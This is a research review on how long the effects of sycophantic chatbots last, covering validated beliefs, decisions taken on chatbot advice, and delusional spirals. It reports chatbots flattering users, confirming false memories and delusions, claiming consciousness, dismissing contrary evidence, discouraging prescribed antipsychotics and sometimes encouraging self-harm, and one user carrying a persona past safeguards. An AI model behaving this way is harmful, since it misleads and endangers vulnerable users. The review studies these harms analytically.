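| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey with misleading questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed false answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

After a week, the gap in false memories between the group that used the confirming chatbot and the control group had shrunk from 25.6 to 16.4 percentage points, so 64% of it remained. It shrank because the control group made more mistakes, not because the chatbot group's false memories faded. The chatbot group also remained more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

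Comparing the confirming chatbot with the scripted one comes closer to isolating the effect of validation, since both asked the same questions and only one gave feedback. The difference between them was 9.6 points at first and 8.4 points a week later, so 88% of it remained. But each group had only about 50 people, and the spread of their answers suggests a margin of error of more than 9 points for the later difference, so the effect of the feedback could have vanished or doubled.

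Even a precise result would not show how long validated opinions last, because remembering a car in a video is different from believing that one was right in a quarrel. The chatbot also did more than validate, since it contradicted one participant who doubted that a robber had a tattoo. It replied that the doubt did not match the records, and the participant later remembered a tattoo.

### From persuasion to validation

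Without a direct measurement of how long the effects of validation last, an estimate has to start from persuasion. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 14% of AI's persuasive effect remained after five to ten months. The effects of validation could plausibly last longer or fade faster, but the reasons for expecting either are inferences.

The effects of validation might last longer than those of persuasion, partly because people who forget what persuaded them can return to their earlier view. Someone whose view a chatbot affirmed has no different view to return to. They can lose the added certainty and still hold the belief they had before the conversation.

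Everyday life may also support a validated belief, because people tend to have friends, news sources and habits that fit what they already think. These same influences pull people back toward their old view when a chatbot has persuaded them to change it. Ibrahim and colleagues note that honest pushback from people close to the user could limit a sycophantic model's influence. However, in one of their experiments, with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation made participants feel more strongly that they had already talked their problem through enough, compared with a neutral one. If they then don't raise it with a friend, they miss a chance to hear another view.

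However, validation often adds little certainty, especially for people who are already nearly certain. Validation without facts also changed political attitudes less than one-sided facts did. The pleasure of hearing that one is right may be brief, and certainty may then return to its usual level as the person thinks about other things or hears other opinions. The flat certainty ratings over three weeks are equally consistent with small boosts that disappear between sessions and with no boost compared with a neutral chatbot.

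The extra certainty from a single validating conversation probably fades at least as fast as the effect of persuasion, while the belief itself remains. If the chatbot supplied one-sided facts, the figures for persuasion are a more reasonable guide. Neither estimate covers users who bring the same belief back to the chatbot every week.

Small effects would also be hard to find at follow-up. Suppose validation raises agreement by 5 pp and individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 pp. An experiment needs about 400 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the immediate effect. If 14% of the effect remains at follow-up, detecting the remaining 0.7 pp takes about 20,000 people per group, or fewer if the analysis uses initial ratings to reduce noise. A follow-up of ordinary size that found no effect would therefore show only that no large effect remained.

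The persistence data apply more directly when the harm is a missed correction. Suppose an accurate answer would have lowered a user's belief in a false claim by 10 pp, but a sycophantic model left it unchanged. The harm then lasts as long as the correction would have. In the experiment on psychology myths, 58% of the effect of a debunking dialogue remained after two months. At that rate, this user's belief would be 5.8 pp further from the truth after two months than if the model had answered accurately.

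## Decisions taken on a chatbot's advice

A changed belief tends to weaken on its own, but most decisions stay in force until someone reverses them. So when someone has resigned, ended a relationship, paid for something or stopped taking a medicine, the retention share of the belief behind the decision is a poor guide to how much of the harm remains.

### What it costs to undo a decision

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) used a four-level scale to grade the advice GPT-4o had given people about their health, careers and relationships.

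| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Easily reversible | Messages, minor purchases, temporary commitments |
| Moderately reversible | Changing jobs, moving, ending a relationship |
| Difficult to reverse | Marriage, major financial decisions, legal commitments |
| Irreversible | Public statements, certain medical decisions, some legal actions |

How hard a decision is to undo also depends on other people and on time. A former employer may have filled the job, and a former partner may not want to come back. Someone who has stopped taking a medicine can often start again, but may not recover from harm suffered while off it. A message can also do lasting damage if the recipient reads it before the sender reconsiders.

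Some decisions also lead to others. A woman who resigns because a chatbot agreed that her manager was unfair might take a job in another city, sign a lease there and move her children to a new school. Each step makes it harder to go back, and she may have good reasons for each, even if she no longer believes her manager was unfair.

Other decisions keep having effects because nobody reviews them. Suppose a man invests £10,000 in a fund that a chatbot recommends, and its fees are half a percentage point a year higher than those of an otherwise identical fund. The higher fees cost him about £50 in the first year. If the cheaper fund grows by 5% a year after fees and his by 4.5%, he will be about £5,800 worse off after 30 years, though he may have forgotten the conversation within a week. A warning from the developer could still help him years later, because he could switch funds and stop paying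 the extra fees at any time, but it would help the woman much less once her old job was gone.

### How often people follow the advice

In July 2025, Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran a randomized experiment with 2,302 people who were broadly representative of the British population. Most participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done.

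Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. So did 59.5% of the control group, which is high for a chat about hobbies. Some of these people had probably just tried a small suggestion, and others may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The study relied only on what participants reported.

Neither figure shows how many people acted differently because of the advice. Someone who already planned to see a doctor counts as having followed the chatbot's advice if it recommended seeing one. People were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the chatbot did more than reinforce plans people already had, but this is a correlation. Measuring how often the advice changed a decision would require a record of what people intended beforehand or a group that received different advice.

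People also followed advice on serious problems. The researchers measured severity by combining participants' own ratings of their problem with a language model's ratings. People with moderately severe problems were the most likely to follow the advice, but 62% of those with very severe problems also said they had. People were not clearly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were high, as judged by how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the recommended action was. But most participants had brought relatively low-stakes issues, so the study offers little evidence about decisions such as a divorce.

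On average, the advice made no lasting difference to well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about a hobby. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared. By then, symptoms of depression or anxiety had noticeably worsened in 6% to 8% of participants in every group. These results are reassuring about ordinary advice, but the consequences of leaving a job or a partner may take longer than three weeks to appear, and a few bad outcomes would hardly change the average.

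The results also don't show how people respond to bad advice, because the researchers had a second model check every reply and replace any it flagged as harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) took a similar precaution in *Tailored to you*, a five-day study of relationship advice. Their model sometimes made conversations more emotional in a pilot, so they changed its instructions before the main experiment. These precautions protect participants, but they also prevent the studies from testing some of the behavior that would matter most in a faulty model.

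In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, participants seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. Such skepticism may offer little protection against sycophancy, because people are less likely to notice a weak argument for something they already want to do. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, the overall sycophancy of a conversation did not predict whether people followed the advice, though an exploratory analysis found that they followed it more often when the chatbot had flattered them more. People randomly assigned a chatbot that had personal details about them were also slightly more likely to follow its advice (77.7%, compared with 73.6%).

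### Acting without a change of mind

A chatbot can lead people to act on a view they already hold. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, involving 14,779 people, in which AI models asked British adults to sign one of eight real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if participants went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and clicked to sign.

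A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with a neutral chat. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight versions in the second, where it was not statistically significant. The second correlation is weak evidence, because all eight versions raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points.

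In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among those who already supported it. This may explain why the two effects differed.

This matters for sycophantic models, whose users often arrive with a view or a plan. Someone thinking of leaving a partner may already believe the relationship is bad, and a chatbot's approval could be enough to make them leave. A researcher who measured only their opinion of the relationship might find almost no immediate effect and conclude that nothing could persist. However, the petition chatbots urged people to act rather than just approving, and signing a petition is a much smaller step than ending a relationship.

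People who signed the petition also agreed to receive email updates from the organization behind it, so a single conversation could lead to a series of messages supporting the same cause.

### A donation and the willingness to give again

Researchers can test whether a willingness to act lasts by offering people the same choice again, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with donations to Save the Children. In the first session, Claude Opus 4.6 told participants what individual donations achieve and raised the share of their £1 bonus that they donated by 21.3 percentage points, while professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 points. Across the 1,528 people who talked with the AI, the increase amounts to about £325.

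The charity kept the £325, but neither effect on willingness to give was detectable at the second offer, about four and a half months later. The AI's lead over the fundraisers had shrunk from 14.7 points to 1.4 points (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

Some of the original effect may have remained. The first session's estimate of the AI's effect had a margin of error of 4.7 points, and the follow-up was probably no more precise. If 14% of the effect had remained, as it did for political attitudes in the same paper, the difference would have been about 3 points, which the follow-up could easily have missed. The result therefore doesn't show that willingness to give fades faster than a political opinion.

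The donation was also a one-time gift. If participants had signed up to give £1 a month, the total donated would have kept growing until they canceled, even as their willingness to give faded.

### Signs of action in conversation logs

Experimenters cannot ethically encourage people to make ruinous decisions, but records of ordinary chatbot use may contain examples of them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations and summarize groups of similar ones.

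The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. In most cases, they could judge only whether a conversation had the potential to do this. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the most common cause was sycophantic validation.

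They also looked for signs that the harm had occurred:

- In 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100, a user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief.
- In 0.018%, about one in 5,600, a user appeared to have acted against their own values.

These rates are low, but chatbots have a very large number of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the figure the researchers use as an illustration, about 48,000 a day would show signs of a distorted belief and 18,000 would show signs of a distorted action.

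Some users who had adopted distorted beliefs thought that the police or intelligence services were watching them. Users in this group filed documents, ended relationships, moved away or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended.

Other users had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had written or helped write. Many regretted it immediately, with comments such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But by then some had had a worse argument or been blocked by the other person.

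In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with signs of a distorted belief received a larger share of positive ratings than average. Those with signs of a distorted action received a smaller share, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore tend to find the regretted messages and miss the false beliefs.

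The logs show only what users wrote in a single conversation, so the researchers could not know if someone resigned a week later, or came to regret a breakup and never told Claude. They therefore consider their rates a probable lower bound. But because such cases are rare, classification errors could also have made the rates too high. If the classifier had wrongly flagged just one conversation in 10,000, more than half of the apparent cases of distorted action would have been errors.

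There was also no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these users would have ended the relationship or sent an angry message anyway. The rates come from one company's product, whose users and behavior may differ from those of other chatbots.

The 0.018% in this study and the 75.6% in the personal-advice experiment are compatible because they measure different things. Luettgau and colleagues later asked every participant whether they had followed any advice, good or bad. Sharma and colleagues counted only actions that seemed to go against the user's values and that the user had mentioned in the same conversation. Neither figure estimates how often people make a harmful decision because of a chatbot.

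### Whether acting strengthens the belief

Acting on advice may give people another reason to believe the advice was right. According to psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, people are uncomfortable with information that counts against something they have done, and they can reduce this discomfort by thinking more highly of their choice. If this happens after people act on a chatbot's advice, the belief behind their decision could last longer than it would if they had only talked about it.

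*Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (Brehm, 1956) is the classic experiment on this kind of self-justification. Brehm asked 225 students to rate eight products, including a toaster and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. He let most of them choose one of two products as payment, and then everyone rated all eight again. When the two products had been almost equally attractive and the students had read nothing new about them, the gap between the chosen and the rejected product grew by 0.92 points, mostly because students lowered their ratings of the rejected product. Students who were given a product without choosing it did not come to like it more.

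Chen and Risen argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that such results can appear even if choosing doesn't change what people prefer. Suppose a student slightly prefers the toaster but gives both products a 6, because ratings are imprecise. She therefore chooses the toaster, and her second ratings happen to be closer to her real opinion. The gap between her ratings has grown, although she preferred the toaster all along. Brehm also left out 48 students who had chosen the product they rated lower, which could add to this problem, although he reported that leaving them out did not explain his main results.

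Chen and Risen tested their argument by having some people rate the options twice before choosing. As *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains, the choice could not have affected either rating, yet the gap between the options still grew. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman later combined the results of experiments designed to avoid this problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences. The effect therefore appears real, but Brehm's figures may exaggerate it.

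There is less agreement about how long a choice changes people's preferences. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an early experiment on choosing between jobs in which the change had disappeared after 90 minutes. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants chose between faces, and their ratings of attractiveness showed no effect two weeks later. But a study of only 39 people by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and colleagues found that choices between holiday destinations still affected preferences three years later, according to PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make*.

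A literature search found no experiment that tested self-justification in people who had acted on a chatbot's advice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a theoretical paper on how AI shapes what people want, discusses self-justification and the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it. Kanwal and Tran read the research as showing that choosing changes preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with. Many people who ask a chatbot what to do may have such preferences.

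The existing data on AI advice have several possible explanations. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, people who had followed the advice rated its benefit to them about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. They may have been justifying their decision, the advice may have helped, or they may already have been readier for a change. In the donation experiment, giving once did not make people measurably more generous later, but people need little justification for giving away part of an unexpected £1. Many of the Claude users who had sent messages regretted them instead of defending them. Those who had acted on a conspiracy belief mostly kept it, perhaps because they had been the most convinced from the start.

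To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give everyone the same advice and let only a randomly chosen half act on it. For example, they could have a chatbot argue for a charity and then offer half of the participants the chance to donate. Months later, they would ask everyone how much good the charity does. If the group that could donate gave higher estimates, acting on the advice would have helped to preserve the belief.

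## Delusional beliefs built up over long conversations

In rare cases, people who talk with an affirming chatbot for weeks or months come to believe that it is conscious, that they have made a historic discovery or that someone is watching them. Psychiatrists call a belief a delusion if it stays fixed despite evidence against it. The press often calls these cases "AI psychosis". Delusions are a main symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can also involve hallucinations and disordered thinking. The retention shares from experiments are a poor guide to how long such beliefs last, because the experiments mostly measured ordinary opinions after short conversations, and delusions resist evidence that would weaken an opinion.

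### How the conversations develop

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. The researchers found these people through a survey, journalists and the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI. The logs contain 391,562 messages, including more than 121,000 from one person's log over 19 months. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of messages came from chats with GPT-4o.

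The team drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviors and had a Gemini model check every message for them. The table shows some of the results.

| Behavior | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user has said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it has feelings or is conscious | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
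| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

More than 70% of chatbot messages contained some form of sycophancy, which in this study includes the first two behaviors in the table. These rates are approximate, and the true rates could be considerably lower. In a random sample of 280 checks, the Gemini model marked the behavior being checked as present 49 times, while human raters did so only 25 times. The rates also don't describe ordinary chatbot use, because the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

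Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who had been through a delusional spiral with a chatbot. Many had first used the chatbot for work or creative projects and later turned to it for emotional support, role-play or help with an ambitious theory, which the chatbot praised.

The logs contain similar cases. One user was discussing physics when the chatbot gave a wrong explanation. The user came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. Another started out writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing the chatbot was a conscious version of one of the characters.

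All 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or friendship with it. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to return it, or to claim to be conscious, within its next few messages. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who are already attached to a chatbot may talk to it for longer.

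Some chatbots also undermined attempts to correct the belief. When one user presented articles and accounts from people they knew that contradicted it, the chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered a secret. Another user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the message into new conversations.

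Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

### Recovery, relapse and lasting harm

The chat logs include no diagnoses or mental health outcomes, so evidence of what happened next has to come from doctors, patients and families. Several published cases ended in recovery. The Danish newspaper Weekendavisen reported on a student in his twenties who gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked it for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT kept confirming these ideas, even while he was in a psychiatric ward.

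He left the hospital on the fifth day and never took the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed. Three weeks later, they found no delusions, and after seven months he had no symptoms and was working full time. He later told them he had still been psychotic when he left but had known what to say to be discharged, so a medical record can date a recovery too early.

In another case, the delusion returned after treatment. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis. While short of sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, she became convinced that she could talk to her dead brother through GPT-4o. The chatbot warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her she was "at the edge of something". Doctors treated her with antipsychotic medicine, and the delusion disappeared during a week in the hospital,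 but it later came back.

Three months later, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, lost sleep while traveling and gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, so the conversations may not have caused the relapse. She was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate" and which had done little to encourage the delusion. She recovered after three more days in the hospital.

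Doctors have also restricted chatbot use as part of treatment. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who became manic (abnormally elated, restless and sleepless) after taking several drugs, including psilocybin and ketamine. GPT-4o told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic that doctors had prescribed. In the hospital, he agreed to take it, and his care plan banned him from using ChatGPT.

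His grandiose ideas weakened over two weeks. He was still mildly manic when he entered a second hospital, but he recovered there over several weeks, after stopping the medicine. Sleep, therapy, time away from drugs and the ban on ChatGPT could all have helped, and it's impossible to separate their effects in this case.

This patient also gave the same prompt to a different language model, which suggested he speak to a doctor or other health professional. He describes the contrast as a lesson about safeguards, not as what ended his episode. None of the case reports discussed here credits a second chatbot's opinion with ending a delusion.

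*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a slower recovery in a 19-year-old who believed that online media contained coded messages about a mission. After six weeks on antipsychotic tablets, he had improved little, and his care team discovered that a chatbot he called Noah had been encouraging him to skip doses. They switched him to long-acting injections and explained how chatbots work. He agreed to delete his chat history and use chatbots only briefly and under supervision. His conviction weakened over about three months, but the paper does not report that it disappeared.

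The illness can also outlast the delusion. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested she had supernatural powers. Her manic symptoms, including delusions, resolved after three weeks of medication and intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first came to the hospital, she became depressed, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. She had a family history of mood disorders, so the chatbot may have had little to do with the lasting illness.

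Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, examined a larger set of 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project by the people affected and their relatives and friends. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 of them. A third of all the reports mentioned the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job, and these losses may remain even after the belief has gone. Four reports described a death by suicide.

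Symptoms had lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a duration. Thirty people still had symptoms when the reports were written, while only eight reports mentioned recovery. Most reports mentioned neither outcome, and the form for relatives and friends had no question about recovery, so these numbers don't show that few people recover.

### Why the known cases give no rate of persistence

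The Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues published their model of sycophancy. Lawsuits and press reports have revealed others. These cases can't be used to work out what share of delusions last, because how a case turns out affects whether it becomes known.

Suppose 1,000 people develop a delusion while using a chatbot, and 900 of them give it up within a month. If 2% of those 900 contact a support group, and 30% of the other 100 do, the group will hear from 18 people who recovered quickly and 30 who did not. Lasting delusions will make up 63% of the group's cases, although the true share among all 1,000 people is 10%.

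The bias can also run the other way, because people who still hold a delusion may not think anything is wrong and so may not report it. In the reports that Morrin and colleagues examined, relatives and friends mentioned a loss of insight far more often than the affected people did. Published case reports cover only people who reached a doctor, and doctors may be more likely to write up cases they treated successfully.

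Medical records avoid some of these problems. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a similar search in a Danish psychiatric service, which found 38 patients with potentially harmful chatbot use, though these patients' problems also included eating disorders and self-harm.

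Such searches miss patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots or did not write down the answer. The Danish student's hospital, for example, paid little attention to his ChatGPT use at first. Bergson and colleagues did not follow up on their 28 patients, so their study doesn't show how often the delusions persisted either.

### Cause, amplifier or content

Clinicians disagree about how much chatbots contribute to these illnesses. The Danish student's case is among the strongest evidence for a causal role. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, had not used drugs and generally slept about eight hours a night. He is sure he would not have become ill without ChatGPT, and his psychiatrists agree. However, he was under severe stress, and nobody can observe what would have happened if he had never used it.

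Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and his team found clear signs of delusions in the cases they analyzed, but not the hallucinations or disordered thoughts typical of a chronic illness such as schizophrenia, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. This may be further evidence of a causal role for chatbots, since it could mean that some users have a distinct and more temporary reaction. It could also mean that the accounts left out symptoms or described an illness at an early stage.

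Others see the chatbot mainly as an amplifier. A psychiatrist quoted by UCSF (2026), where Pierre and colleagues work, suggests that some people may have been bound to get sick anyway, but the chatbot made them ill sooner or more severely. Bergson and colleagues classified 18 of their 28 cases this way. They judged that only three were cases where the chatbot had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person.

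Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, but this does not show that the chatbot made healthy people ill. Most of the 28 had been in a psychiatric hospital before, and 25 had taken psychiatric medication. A first psychotic episode can follow years of other mental health problems. People in the early stages of psychosis may also turn to a chatbot to understand what is happening to them, as Bergson's co-author Julia Sheffield told Psychiatric News in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

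A third possibility is that the chatbot only supplies the content of a delusion that would have developed anyway. Psychiatrists have described delusions about machines since at least 1919. In six of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, AI was mainly the object of the delusion, and another 28 patients had delusions about AI without any record of chatbot use. Pierre and colleagues note that their patient's relapse, which ChatGPT had largely not encouraged, fits this explanation, but they conclude from her chat logs that the chatbot clearly helped form her first delusion.

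Some clinicians doubt that the problem is common. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, however, began their study after seeing more patients with delusions about AI. Both experiences are plausible if cases are rare. With 28 patients in more than three years at a large medical center, many doctors would see none.

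Individual cases can't show whether the chatbot changed the course of a delusion. According to *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), research had not yet distinguished a feedback loop, in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs, from an illness that would have taken the same course whatever the chatbot said. Even a reply that encourages a delusion may leave it no worse than another reply would have, because contradicting delusions often doesn't work.

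### What a fix could achieve

If chatbots cause some of these delusions, correcting the model should prevent new cases. It would also stop encouraging the delusions of people who are already ill, though they might still need treatment. If chatbots mainly amplify an illness, correcting the model could make episodes milder or delay them, but the illness could still return. If chatbots only supply the content of delusions, the same number of people would become ill, but their delusions would be about something else.

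Even if a chatbot did not cause a patient's illness, changing it to support treatment could help the patient recover sooner. In two of the cases above, the chatbot had advised a patient against taking prescribed medicine.

Replacing a model does not guarantee such a change. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots on conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional episodes, and found the models still showed behaviors linked to delusions. In the logs that Moore and colleagues analyzed, GPT-5 continued to flatter users and endorse delusions.

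A fix could even strengthen an existing delusion. Users in these logs often feared that the developer would erase "their" conscious chatbot, and this fear appeared to fuel delusions about AI companies. Someone who believes that a company is persecuting a conscious being could take the withdrawal of a model as proof.

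## What happens when the source is removed or the claim retracted

Ordinary beliefs are easier to correct than delusions, but how much of a mistaken belief goes away may depend on what the person learns about its source. A developer can replace a faulty model without telling users, announce that some of the model's answers were wrong, or give users the arguments against those answers. Researchers have run experiments resembling each case. In those that used AI, participants gave their final answers within minutes, so the results show how much of a belief survives at first, but not months later.

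### When the advice stops

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it stops advising them. Participants played a doctor looking for a made-up disease in images of tissue, each containing 2,500 dark and light cells. For half the participants, mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and for the other half, mostly light cells did. Some participants also saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI above each image. In the second experiment, the AI was right about 50 of the 60 images and wrong about the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

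The researchers then switched the AI off and had everyone classify 25 more images, including five of the kind the AI had always got wrong. They repeated the test in a third experiment with 40 images in each phase, and again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of image the AI got wrong. The last column is calculated like a retention share.

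| Experiment | With the AI's advice | After the AI was off | People without the AI | Extra errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | about 45% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% | about 87% |
| 2026, third experiment, no warning | 35% | 24% | 4%, then 6% | about 58% |
| 2026, third experiment, with a warning | 32% | 15% | 4%, then 6% | about 32% |

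(In the third experiment of 2023, the comparison group worked alone only in the first phase, so its 7% serves for both phases.)

People who had used the AI also applied its bias to images it had never advised them on. The second phase included five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the rule could not classify. In the second experiment of 2023, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.9 of these five in line with its earlier mistakes, compared with 2.2 among people who had not. In the third experiment, the averages were 3.7 and 2.7.

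In the third experiment, 81% of participants said they had spotted mistakes in the AI's advice, yet those who had started with the AI kept making many of the same mistakes without it.

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors people kept making after the AI was turned off. People may have stopped looking closely at the images while the AI was on and needed time to start again, or they may have learned a new rule from its advice. If they had only needed time, they should have made fewer errors as they went on working alone. In the third experiment, errors did not fall significantly during that time, and the results for the evenly mixed images also suggest that people had learned a rule. But in the second experiment, errors fell by half as soon as the AI was off, so some of the earlier errors must have depended on seeing its advice.

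The 2023 paper describes this as a long-term influence on behavior, but the unassisted phase came straight after the assisted one, and the third 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes in all. Even the 87% therefore measures what people kept for a few minutes.

In their 2026 study, Vicente and Matute warned some participants beforehand that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the third experiment, the warning hardly reduced errors while the AI was on. After the AI was off, only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, and Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from acquiring the bias. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant. Stronger support comes from the second experiment, in which all 198 people used the AI and the warned group made significantly fewer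 errors over the whole task. A developer can display such a warning from the start, but a warning issued after the developer discovers a fault will come too late to work this way.

Pictures can have a similar aftereffect. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people images of financial managers generated with Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the images, although men of all races make up only 44% of financial managers in the United States. Before and after seeing the images, participants chose who was most likely to be a financial manager from photographs of six people of different races and sexes.

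Participants picked the white man 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The changes in the two groups differed by about 7 percentage points, with an interval from 1 to 13 points.

In Glickman and Sharot's two other main experiments, participants judged the average mood of a group of faces, or estimated how many dots were moving to the right, before they saw the AI's answer for that item. They could not have copied that answer, so they must have learned the AI's bias from earlier items. But the AI kept supplying new answers throughout, so these experiments can't show how much of that bias people would have kept without it. Glickman and Sharot say researchers still need to study how long the effect lasts.

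Participants in the dot experiment also thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. People who don't realize that a chatbot has changed their judgment have little reason to reconsider that judgment once the chatbot is gone.

### When people learn that the feedback was false

People often go on believing praise to some extent even after they learn it was made up. Psychologists call this belief perseverance, meaning that a belief survives after the evidence that produced it has been withdrawn.

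Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, demonstrated belief perseverance in two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of their sensitivity to other people. The researchers decided at random who would appear to do well. According to Changing Minds' *Belief Perseverance*, they told a third of the participants that they had got 10 of 25 answers right, a third 17, and a third 24.

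Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them the truth at the end, which is called debriefing. Ross and colleagues compared two kinds. In an "outcome" debriefing, they told participants that their scores were random and fixed in advance. Participants understood and accepted this, but the false scores still substantially influenced how they saw their own ability. In a "process" debriefing, the researchers also discussed belief perseverance, which was generally enough to remove the false self-assessment.

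In the second experiment, other students watched the test and overheard the debriefing. After the outcome debriefing, they too kept much of their first impression of the participant's ability. A false impression can therefore persist in bystanders, whose own pride is not at stake.

Ross and colleagues suggest that a belief may outlast a retraction because people have already explained the result to themselves. A student who hears that she got 24 answers right might remember that friends often come to her with their problems, and conclude that she has a gift for understanding people. Her friends still come to her after she learns that the score was invented, so her conclusion still seems to have support. A process debriefing may work better because it gives her a reason to question the explanation as well as the score.

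This is the laboratory finding on retraction that most closely resembles what happens when a developer admits that its model flattered people. In both cases, someone receives praise and later learns that they would have received it whatever they had done. But the two cases differ in important ways.

A random score carries no information, so the researchers could retract it completely. But a chatbot that praises every business plan will sometimes praise a good one. The developer can say that the model was too agreeable, but it usually can't tell a particular user which answers were wrong, so each user can decide that their own praise was deserved. A chatbot also gives reasons, some of which may be true even after the developer has apologized for the tone.

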